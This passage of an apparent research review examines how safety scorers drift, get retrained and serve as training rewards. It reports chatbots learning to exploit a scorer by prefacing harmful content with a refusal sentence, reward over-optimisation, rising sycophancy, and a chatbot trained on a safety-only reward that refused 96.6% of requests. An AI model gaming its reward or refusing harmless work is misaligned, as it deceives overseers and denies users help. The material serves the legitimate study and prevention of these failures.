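| Llama 3B, one month | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3B, one week | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| TinyLlama (a third of the size), one month | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3B with only its last layer trained, one month | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

*Share of jailbreaks missed when the detector flags 1% of harmless prompts.*

The researchers ran most of these tests only once, and the never-retrained detector in the top row has a margin of error of two points. The one-point changes from self-labelling in the last two rows could therefore be chance. The gap in those rows between retraining on a detector's own labels and retraining on correct ones is four to five points, which is much less likely to be chance. Retraining less often also raised the miss rate, from 2.5% with weekly retraining to 3.7% with retraining every two months, when the detector started with one week of data. Retraining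 only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save computation, raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly higher than with no retraining.

### When the next attack is unlike the last

Piet and colleagues then tested the self-trained detector on two automated attacks absent from their data. It caught 10% of the successful prompts from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG, which adds a computed string of characters.

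They did not retrain the detector on these prompts, but retraining it on its own labels would probably have made things worse. If a detector catches 10 of 100 prompts from a new attack, the next training set will contain 10 labelled as jailbreaks and 90 labelled as harmless. Retraining would then teach the detector that such prompts are usually safe.

The researchers' alternative, active monitoring, tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it accompanied. Software then combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counts the different kinds of harm in the answers. If there are five or more, it is classed as a jailbreak. This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. It missed 4.1% of the successful ordinary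 jailbreaks, far more than the self-trained detector did, so the researchers suggest using it to find new threats for people to examine. It can only find harm that another scorer, OpenAI's moderation service, detects.

The slow change in this study comes partly from how the researchers built the data. They drew 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from only 76 texts on a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. They made ten random draws a day, favouring texts that were popular or becoming so. Each text therefore appears about 39 times on average, with a different harmful request each time, and a detector that recognises its first few appearances will probably recognise the rest. The attackers in this study also don't know about the detector or try to evade it. In real use, some would, and attacks might change faster.

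The study is about prompts, so its error rates don't apply to scorers that grade answers. It also assumes that the correct label for a prompt never changes, so it excludes label drift.

### Whether people's labels change

Hate-speech classifiers also lose accuracy over time. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful terms and their meanings over more than a century, cites earlier studies in which such classifiers were much less accurate on texts written long before or after their training data. Input shift or label drift could explain the drop, and only relabelling the same texts can distinguish the two.

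No published study appears to have done this with chatbot answers over a gap of years. The nearest equivalent, *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), compared toxicity labels from 2017, 2022 and 2023 on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. Its measure divides the agreement between two groups of annotators by the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. A value of 1 means that people agree with the other group as much as with their own.

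Agreement was 0.65 between the 2017 annotators and the 2022 control group, whose members were neither African American nor LGBTQ. It was between 0.80 and 0.84 for each pair of 2022 groups (control, African American and LGBTQ). Labels therefore seemed to differ more between the two years than between identity groups, which looks like label drift.

The 2023 labels don't fit a steady shift in norms, which should have made them closer to the 2022 labels than to the 2017 ones. They came from two pools of annotators experienced in subjective labelling tasks, who scored 0.73 and 0.85 against the 2017 annotators but only 0.19 and 0.42 against the 2022 control group. Dutta and colleagues conclude that annotators' backgrounds mattered more than the date. This is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, since the 2023 data consists of ten people's labels on 50 comments and agreement within every group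 was low. Because the type of annotator changed along with the year, the study can't isolate the effect of time.

People also disagree with themselves over much shorter periods. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowd-workers judged 50 texts as offensive or not, then judged them again two weeks later. They repeated their own verdict 74.4% of the time, not much more often than two different workers agreed with each other (68.3%). The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so consistency on ordinary texts is probably higher.

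Norms are unlikely to have shifted in two weeks, so a study of label drift needs to compare its results with relabelling after a similarly short gap. It should also count the changes in each direction. Suppose someone labels 500 of 1,000 texts harmful and later changes 250 of the labels. If 125 change each way, the harmful share stays at 50%. If 175 change to harmful and 75 to safe, it rises to 60%, though the person was equally inconsistent in both cases. Researchers seldom collect the data needed for such checks. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

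Correcting mistakes can also look like drift. *Digital Guardians* (2025) compared the labels in a test set of German newspaper comments with GPT-4o's verdicts and picked out 314 comments for review. Three annotators judged these afresh and agreed with GPT-4o on about 64%. The number of comments labelled as hate speech rose from 329 to 401, or from 20.7% to 25.2% of the set. The changes were meant to correct errors, but someone who saw only the two versions might conclude that German readers had become stricter. Any mistakes that GPT-4o shared with the original annotators would have stayed in the data.

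Developers can also change definitions deliberately, which at least leaves a record. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes how Meta's Llama Guard moved from an early list of six harm categories to 13 hazards from MLCommons. Each version was trained and tested under its own list, so good results for both are not evidence that their harm rates are comparable.

### Scorers that read the definition

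One response to changing definitions is to have the scorer read a written policy each time it runs, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter scorer to interpret policies instead of memorising one. They report that it was at least as accurate as leading general-purpose models in seven areas of harm.

In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether such a scorer gives consistent results when its instructions change. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on about 28,000 examples with fixed grading instructions and about 27,000 with instructions that GPT-4.1 wrote for each example. They gave GPT-4.1 the correct label and discarded any instructions that did not lead a separate judge to the same label. Training began with only the fixed instructions, then gradually added the example-specific ones.

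The test used 520 human-labelled prompt-and-answer pairs about finance, with three sets of instructions for judging the answers. The criterion in one set was whether the answer carried out a harmful behaviour, in another whether it broke a stated policy, and in the third whether it helped an attacker with a financial crime or similar goal.

| Scorer | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
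| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 59.6% | 84.2% | 24.6 points |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 92.2% | 94.6% | 2.4 points |
| Lim and colleagues, fixed instructions only | 91.7% | 93.2% | 1.4 points |
| Lim and colleagues, both kinds mixed from the start | 89.2% | 92.8% | 3.6 points |
| Lim and colleagues, varied instructions added gradually | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.8 points |

The difference from Llama Guard 3 is large, though that scorer was built for its own template and list of hazards. The evidence for the gradual schedule is weaker, because on 520 pairs a range of 0.8 points is four answers and 1.4 points is about seven.

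The larger limitation is that the correct labels stay the same under all three sets of instructions, so a scorer that ignored its instructions completely would have a range of zero. The test therefore measures whether a scorer handles rewording, not whether it follows a new definition. To test that, researchers need texts whose correct label changes with the policy.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) judges the same image under different policies. Its results show that recognising unsafe content and following a policy change are different abilities. Larger models did better, but size alone did not solve the problem. For text, *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard accepts a policy in its input but still uses its own fixed categories. A developer who edited that policy might wrongly assume the scorer had adopted the new definition.

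Hartmann and colleagues also object that developers version their prompts no more carefully than they versioned their models. Editing one sentence of a policy can change every later harm rate, and readers can't detect the edit from a published percentage. This is easier to fix than silent retraining because a policy is short enough to publish beside each result. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one way to control the edits. Software can propose changes to a draft of the policy but can't alter the live version, and developers test each draft on examples that weren't used to write it.

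A version number also has to cover everything that affects the verdict. *LiSA* (2026) keeps its scorer fixed but periodically updates a memory of rules drawn from users' corrections, so two copies with the same scorer but different memories could classify the same answer differently.

### The same texts, scored again by Perspective

The best evidence on how retraining affects published results comes from Perspective. In 2020, researchers released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings, or prompts, with Perspective's toxicity scores, for testing how language models continue them. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues scored the same prompts again in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number above the toxicity threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% decrease, but these counts give 46%.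 About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

Many of the largest changes look like repairs. The older version scored "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" at 0.84, and the newer one scored it at 0.11. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores rose for misspelled and compound swear words that the older version had missed. Changed standards don't explain the arthropod score, although Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that text considered toxic in 2020 may no longer be toxic by Perspective's current standards. These are the most extreme cases, however, and the researchers collected no new human labels, so the share of the 10,000 changes that were improvements is unknown.

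The repairs made old and new results impossible to compare. HELM, a public benchmark that adds new language models over time, scored each model's outputs when the model was added and then kept the scores. Its toxicity table therefore mixed scores from several versions of Perspective, although the benchmark was only about six months old. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd (1st is the least toxic) because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small change moved it twelve places because many models had similar scores, with less than two percentage points separating 17th place from 34th after rescoring.

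The problem is larger for researchers who copy results from earlier papers. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published score of 33.2%, which is the average toxicity of the worst of 25 outputs for each prompt. A few months later, Perspective scored the same outputs at 23.6%. A new method no better than UDDIA, scored with the newer version, could have appeared almost ten points better than the published result.

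Rescoring only the models' continuations creates a subtler error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Under the old scores, the toxic group includes thousands of prompts that the newer scorer rates as non-toxic, and such prompts lead to fewer toxic continuations. Models therefore looked less toxic when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations than when they also rescored the prompts.

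### What closes with Perspective

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement. One reason Jigsaw gives for the closure is falling demand for a standalone tool. It stopped accepting access requests in February 2026, so only people who already had access can run checks before Perspective closes.

After the closure, nobody outside the company will be able to score new text with Perspective. Researchers won't be able to reword an old example to see why it scored highly, or run a new chatbot on an old benchmark and compare the result with earlier ones. They also won't be able to find undocumented behaviour by experiment. Hartmann and colleagues cite researchers who reported in 2023 that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its documentation. A long chatbot answer that became abusive after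 its opening paragraph could have been scored as harmless. The older versions behind many published results were already unavailable, because users could never choose which version scored their texts.

To preserve some of this, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million text snippets. Each record has six scores, for toxicity and related qualities such as insult and threat, along with the time of scoring and an identifier that links it to the original dataset. The archive leaves out the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences and access restrictions. Anyone who wants to read them must obtain each dataset separately, and some social media posts may have disappeared.

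The archive includes nearly 200,000 records from RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare Perspective's 2020 scores with those from its final year. They can also run a new scorer on the archived texts and find where it differs from Perspective. But the archive captures Perspective only as it was late in its life, so it can't reproduce the scores behind a paper from 2019 or 2022. Perspective never disclosed version numbers, so researchers can only infer the version behind a record from when the text was scored. The released list of datasets also omits HELM's model outputs, but those are public, and someone with access to Perspective could still rescore them before the service closes.

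Active monitoring relies on OpenAI's moderation service, which carries the same risk. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users of the service call a "latest" version, and OpenAI can replace the model behind that name.

### Updating a scorer without losing the comparison

Whether updating a scorer helps depends on what it is used for. A live filter should use the most accurate version available, so weekly retraining suits it. But weekly retraining would make a chart of monthly attack rates hard to interpret, because more than forty versions of the detector would have produced ten months of data. A rise could come from more attacks or a better detector.

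Freezing the scorer removes that ambiguity but lets its errors grow as the inputs change. Suppose 20% of the texts in a test are harmful and the scorer flags no harmless ones. If the share of harmful texts it misses rises from 0.2% to 5.5%, as it did in the jailbreak study, the measured rate falls only from 20.0% to 18.9%. If a new attack leaves it catching 10% of harmful texts, the measured rate falls to 2%. A frozen scorer can therefore remain usable through gradual change for some time, but developers need to audit it whenever a very different attack or chatbot appears.

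When a developer does replace the scorer, an overlap period shows how much of a change comes from the replacement. In this invented example, both versions score the answers of two chatbots:

| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Spring chatbot | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Autumn chatbot | 7.5% | 5.0% |

A developer who switched scorers between the two releases would publish 8.0% and then 5.0%, an apparent fall of three points, although using either scorer for both releases would show a fall of half a point. Subtracting 2.5 points from all the older results would not reliably correct them, because Perspective's retraining did not affect every system equally. When Pozzobon and colleagues compared methods for reducing toxicity, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others after rescoring, and another method looked better.

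Rescoring all the old answers with the new version is safer, if the developer kept them. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish model outputs with their scores and the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they recommend rescoring a control set of texts with each addition, which can reveal even unannounced changes to the scorer. If the control scores change, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore all the earlier models and mark or remove any results they can't update.

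Rescoring makes results consistent but doesn't show which version of the scorer is more accurate. To find out, people only need to label the texts on which the two versions disagree. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those texts can't affect the difference in accuracy. For Perspective, human labels on a random 300 of the roughly 10,000 changed verdicts would have shown what share were corrections, to within about six percentage points.

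## When the scorer filters data, guides training and grades the result

Replacing a scorer changes a benchmark's results but not the chatbots being tested. Many developers also use a scorer while they build a chatbot, and its mistakes then affect the chatbot's behavior. This can happen in four ways.

| Use of the scorer | Effect of missed harm | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | The model learns from harmful text | The model learns less about a harmless topic |
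| Choosing among candidate answers | A harmful answer can win | A good answer loses to a blander one |
| Rewarding answers during training | The missed kind of harm becomes more common | The chatbot avoids or refuses harmless requests |
| Choosing which version to release | A version with hidden harm looks safest | A better version stays unreleased |

If the developer then grades the finished chatbot with the same scorer, these mistakes are likely to stay hidden.

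### Filtering and steering a language model

DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) is the founding experiment on this problem. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways to make its text less toxic:

- They removed web pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the pages, and trained a new model on each set.
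- They generated up to four continuations of each prompt and kept the first one that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, they kept the one with the lowest score.
- They used a small classifier on the model's internal representations to steer it towards less toxic text as it wrote.

The second method used a separately trained BERT classifier so that Perspective would not both choose the outputs and grade them. The separation was only partial, because Perspective still filtered the training text, and its developer, Jigsaw, had also organised the labelling of Civil Comments, the dataset used to train the BERT classifier.

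The methods worked very well by Perspective's scores. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 44% of non-toxic prompts. The strictest training filter lowered this to 17%, and adding the output filter lowered it to 1%. For toxic prompts, the figures were 87%, 41% and 8%.

The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations from each version, with at least three raters per text. Their ratings confirmed that toxicity had fallen, and versions with lower Perspective scores generally got lower toxicity ratings from people too.

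However, the scores had become less informative. After strong intervention, most of the texts that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the most heavily filtered model. Some loss of precision is unavoidable when toxic text becomes rarer, but it also means that lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text. The researchers could not tell whether further reductions would make the model less toxic to people.

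### Who pays for the false alarms

The training filter also increased the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The most heavily filtered model had about the same loss as an unfiltered model with a third of its parameters. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic web pages and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Part of this increase is intended, since a model that has rarely seen abuse should be bad at predicting it.

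Filtering's uneven effect on harmless text is harder to defend. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Loss also rose more on text about marginalised ethnic groups than on text about European Americans, with the largest increase for Hispanic Americans. The original model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

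Perspective also exaggerated the difference between dialects in the model's own output. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective rated at least one of the filtered model's continuations toxic for 22% of the African-American English tweets and 14% of the others. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error for 100 texts per group.

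An output filter can exclude a group almost completely without a noticeable change in loss. If the filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / *n*

A filter that rejected 99% of texts about female actors would therefore add at most 0.046 to the loss on a 100-token text, compared with a typical loss of about 3.4. A developer has to look at what the model writes to detect such filtering.

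### One tool in several roles

Researchers have since used Perspective in several of these roles. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Eighteen critique the tool. Among the other 223 papers, 83 use it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models.

Some researchers label data with Perspective, train models on those labels and then grade the models with Perspective. For example, researchers used Perspective to label the training data for DExperts, a method for steering generated text, and later to grade its results. Researchers often classified text by whether its score passed a threshold, but didn't report the threshold.

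Suppose a scorer wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people and misses politely worded threats. Filtering with this scorer removes the harmless sentences from the training data and keeps the threats, so the model learns to write fewer such sentences and more threats. When the same scorer grades the model, it passes the threats, and the score doesn't reflect the missing sentences. The model gets an excellent score even though both mistakes have made it worse.

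The evidence that this has happened on a large scale is mostly qualitative, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper that their account of the loop rests on such evidence and their literature search. They also put each of the 223 papers in a single category, so the counts don't show how many researchers used Perspective in two roles. DeepMind's experiment did use it in two roles, and human ratings still confirmed that toxicity had fallen. Those ratings also exposed the false positives, so researchers can detect the errors if they don't rely on the scorer alone.

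### Over-optimisation

A scorer's mistakes can affect a chatbot more when the scorer supplies the reward than when it filters data. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. After thousands of repetitions, answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly can become common, even if they were rare at first.

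Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the classic experiment on this in 2022. Instead of collecting new human judgements, they treated one fixed "gold" reward model as the truth and optimised language models against imperfect substitutes for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result. If *K* measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's, the gold score at first rises in proportion to √*K* and later falls. A simple curve with this shape is

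true quality = *a*√*K* − *bK*

The first term is larger when *K* is small and the second when *K* is large, and quality peaks at *K* = (*a*/2*b*)². If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when *K* = 25 and returns to zero at *K* = 100. The substitute's score can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when to stop.

The decline also appears without reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it occurs when a developer generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Keeping the best of *n* gives a *K* of roughly ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.6 for four answers and 3.6 for a hundred, so choosing among a few answers optimises only mildly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of better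 and worse answers. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

These experiments don't show how soon a safety scorer would fail, because their gold standard was a model instead of a person and the scores measured general preference instead of harm. The earlier result on selection showed that quality need never fall if errors are Gaussian and unrelated to true safety. The fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests that the errors of learned rewards don't always meet those conditions.

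### Turning harm labels into a reward

*PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the largest open datasets for this kind of training, with safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs across 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The 28 annotators worked with AI assistance, which made the labels more consistent, so their agreement doesn't show how much people would have agreed on their own.

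A model trained on these labels gives each answer a cost *C*. With *s* = +1 for a harmful answer and *s* = −1 for a harmless one, the training penalty for an answer is

−log σ(*sC*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For a cost of 2, the penalty is 0.13 if people called the answer harmful and 2.13 if they called it harmless. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Reinforcement learning then raises a separate helpfulness score while holding the cost down. The trained chatbots beat their starting versions on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons.

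Ji and colleagues also propose using the cost model to evaluate chatbots. Its scores closely matched human safety grades on answers from several models, and a cost of zero fell near the boundary that people drew between safe and unsafe. These results are good evidence that the cost model can grade chatbots trained in other ways, but weaker evidence that it can grade a chatbot trained to lower this same cost, because that training may have made the cost model's mistakes more common.

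A reward based only on safety has a more obvious flaw, which is that a chatbot can earn it by refusing requests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained a 4-billion-parameter chatbot with a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard called both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Outside graders then rated at least 99.7% of its answers safe, but it refused 96.6% of requests, up from 12.9%. Even if the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, of which 2,000 were harmful, the chatbot must have refused at least 64% of the 210 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard was still correct to classify those refusals as safe.

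Alibaba then added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, and refusals fell to 5.3%. To avoid grading the chatbot with the reward it was trained on, the company used WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model as graders. WildGuard rated 1.9% of the answers unsafe, down from 35.3% before training. The Qwen model rated 13.5% unsafe, down from 52.5%. Both rates fell sharply, but the Qwen model's final rate is seven times WildGuard's, and the report has no human labels to show which is more accurate.

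### Where the remaining harm goes

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained chatbots using a safety judge's scores as rewards, then had people check some of the results. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial product that, like a scorer, answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the answer was harmful. On other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal.

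The researchers tracked harmful answers that Jev passed as safe with at least 93% confidence. They distinguished the number of these answers from their share of all remaining harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers before training and 20 after, and Jev confidently passes 20 of the first group and 10 of the second. The share rises from 20% to 50%, even though the number halves.

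Measured against Qwen3Guard's harm labels, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed as safe became less common in all 11 training runs that used Jev's probability, and significantly so in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. But their share of the remaining harmful answers rose in most comparisons, because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed.

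The result reversed when the researchers rounded Jev's probability to a yes or no in the reward. Confidently passed harm then rose significantly in both Llama runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. After rounding, an answer with a 49% probability of being harmful earns the same reward as one with a 1% probability, so training does nothing to lower that probability further. In 92% of the groups of eight answers, rounding also gave every answer the same reward, which provides no training signal.

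The table shows both Llama runs for each reward. The HarmBench classifier counted successful attacks, and Qwen3Guard counted refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For ordinary instructions, another model compared each trained chatbot's answers with the original chatbot's.

| Reward | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% by definition |
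| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's rounded verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Jev, with GPT-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |

A developer who looked only at successful attacks would approve the rounded reward, since it cut them by more than 40%.

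The WildGuard runs may be an example of a chatbot learning to exploit a scorer's known weakness. Earlier experiments had shown that WildGuard often passes a harmful answer if a refusal sentence comes first. Judged by gpt-oss, one of the reference judges, harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed became more common in both runs, significantly so in one, where they rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of these answers opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, and its labels showed no change. This is one significant result from one judge, without human labels, but it fits the weakness seen in the rewording experiments.

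### What people found in the trained chatbot's answers

Two people labelled 200 answers from the end of two Llama runs trained on Jev's probability. They looked closely at answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and the final human label was harmful for only 13.3% of them. Qwen3Guard had therefore overstated the harm that Jev confidently passed about seven- to ninefold. People judged about 0.1% of the answers that Jev and Qwen3Guard both called safe to be harmful.

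The human labels are also uncertain. The annotators agreed little (kappa 0.21), and they never both called an answer harmful when the scorer had confidently passed it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the remaining harm is in borderline cases that people also find unclear. Training had apparently removed most of the harm that people agree on and left the disputed cases. The developer now most needs labels for those cases, but a single "correct" label is least reliable there.

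In ten cases, Jev confidently passed an answer whose final label was harmful. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of these, and two much stronger judges, gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged one. Some of the ten may not be mistakes by Jev, because the annotators were so divided, but a stronger judge still isn't a substitute for asking people.

False alarms affected the chatbots too. In one set-up, the researchers sent Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly called 58.1% of the harmless answers among them harmful. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 28.7% to 49.7% in one run and 39.3% in the other. Qwen2.5's refusals rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9% with Jev's probability alone, so GPT-4o-mini's false alarms are not the only cause.

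### Choosing which version to release

A scorer can also shape a product without being used in training, if the developer uses it to decide which version to release. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and training rewards as related problems, because selecting by a measure and optimising for it can both expose the difference between the measure and its goal.

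Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that all give harmful answers 5% of the time, and tests each on 300 prompts. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will be about 3%. The developer releases that version and describes it as safer. Testing it on new prompts removes the effect of luck, but not a consistent error, such as a scorer's tendency to pass harmful answers written in that version's style.

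Two Llama runs with the same reward finished with attack success rates of 4.0% and 15.3%. Lee and colleagues note that results often differed more between checkpoints from a single run than between training methods.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) used one judge both to prepare the data and to choose the winner. The researchers wanted to train chatbots with DPO on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. They started with 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer. It labeled 82.2% of the preferred answers from PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two answers was safer. In the Anthropic data, it labeled 87.2% of the rejected answers safe, because "rejected" often meant less helpful. Only 10,931 usable pairs remained.

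GPT-4o-mini then graded the results. Ordinary DPO produced harmful answers 23.5% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the new method, which moves from easier pairs to harder ones. If GPT-4o-mini consistently rates some kind of harmful answer as safe, such answers could enter the training data as safe examples and pass the final test too. Both methods used the same cleaned data, so this is a bigger problem for the absolute rates than for the comparison between methods.

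In the earlier audit of 200 answers, this judge agreed with 93% of the human labels, compared with 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Nearly all of the judge's errors were missed harm. The researchers argue that these misses make their method's advantage look smaller than it is, because ordinary DPO produces more harm for the judge to miss.

That follows if the judge misses the same share of each method's harmful answers. But the earlier calculation assumed that 13% of the answers the judge passes are harmful. If that holds for both methods, the true rates are about 33% and 22%, and the advantage shrinks from 13.6 points to about 12. If the figure were 26% for the new method and still 13% for the other, the advantage would disappear. The paper reports only one overall agreement rate, and 200 answers spread over three training conditions are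 too few to distinguish 13% from 26% reliably. The new method is probably better, but the evidence would be much stronger if the paper had reported a separate error rate for each method.

### A separate scorer for grading

Grading with a different model is the easiest safeguard, and it is becoming common. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chatbots to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. They used one model to supply the reward and another to measure harm, to avoid "circular evaluation".

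The three researchers also rated 150 answers. The grader agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 versus 0.81). It rated harm lower than they did in two of the three test environments, so Eshuijs and colleagues trust it to track changes during training but not to measure absolute levels of harm.

Their results also show why developers need to test a chatbot after training. Before training, three sizes of one chatbot family had no measurable tendency to exploit vulnerable users. Afterward, the smallest of the three had become more exploitative than models in the same family that were smaller still. Developers could not have predicted this by auditing the chatbots before training.

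A separate scorer may still share the first one's mistakes. Before any training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 harmful answers with human labels, and it confidently passed 30. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If their mistakes were unrelated to Jev's, each would have missed about three. If training removed all harm except those 30 answers, a second scorer that misses 11% of harmful answers in general would be expected to catch about 27 of them, but with this overlap it would catch only 15. It would therefore be much less sensitive after training than its published error rate suggests.

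A grader trained on different labels, with a different design, is more independent of the reward scorer than a newer version of that scorer would be, and so more useful. Developers also have to keep the grader out of everyday decisions, because if they repeatedly adjust the chatbot until its results on the grader look good, they have started to optimise against the grader too.

### Looking for exploits during training

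Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to catch exploitation while it develops. They train one model, the hacker, to earn high rewards by exploiting a fixed reward model. A second model, the auditor, learns to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal representations. When the real training begins, the auditor estimates the probability *A* that an answer deserves its reward *R*, and the chatbot receives

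*R* × *A*^γ

where γ controls how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, an answer that the auditor gives a 30% chance of being genuine keeps only 9% of its reward.

Sycophancy here is the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user disagrees. On Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised it from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the auditor, it rose only to 36.4%, and helpfulness stayed almost the same. When the reward model was retrained on the hacker's exploits, sycophancy rose to 43.1%.

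Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, long-windedness and cheating on programming tests, but not on harm scorers. Their auditor requires examples of answers known to be good, which they checked against a separate measure for each task. For harm, that measure would have to come from people, who disagree with one another. The auditor also uses only the reward model's representations, so if those don't distinguish a working recipe from a useless one, the auditor can't either.

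### Human audits of the trained chatbot

Each version needs its own audit, but random sampling alone is inefficient once training has made harm rare. In the main Llama run, 0.54% of answers were harmful but confidently passed by the scorer. At that rate, a random sample of 200 answers would contain about one such case.

Lee and colleagues therefore sampled answers based on whether Jev and Qwen3Guard agreed, so that people would mostly read likely mistakes. As in the earlier audits, the developer also needs a random sample of the answers that both scorers pass. If people read 300 of these and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful answers among all those that both scorers pass is probably below 1%. That limit may be low enough for insults but not for instructions to build a weapon.

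### What an imperfect target can still achieve

The evidence mostly supports the view that training against a flawed scorer is better than not training at all. People found DeepMind's models less toxic when the training data had been filtered with Perspective. In the curriculum study, the researchers started with chatbots whose safety training others had removed. GPT-4o-mini judged about 85% of these chatbots' answers harmful, and the best method brought that down to about 22%, even with the less favourable correction above. Jev missed 11% of harmful answers before training but was still useful as a reward, because most harmful answers were of kinds it recognised.

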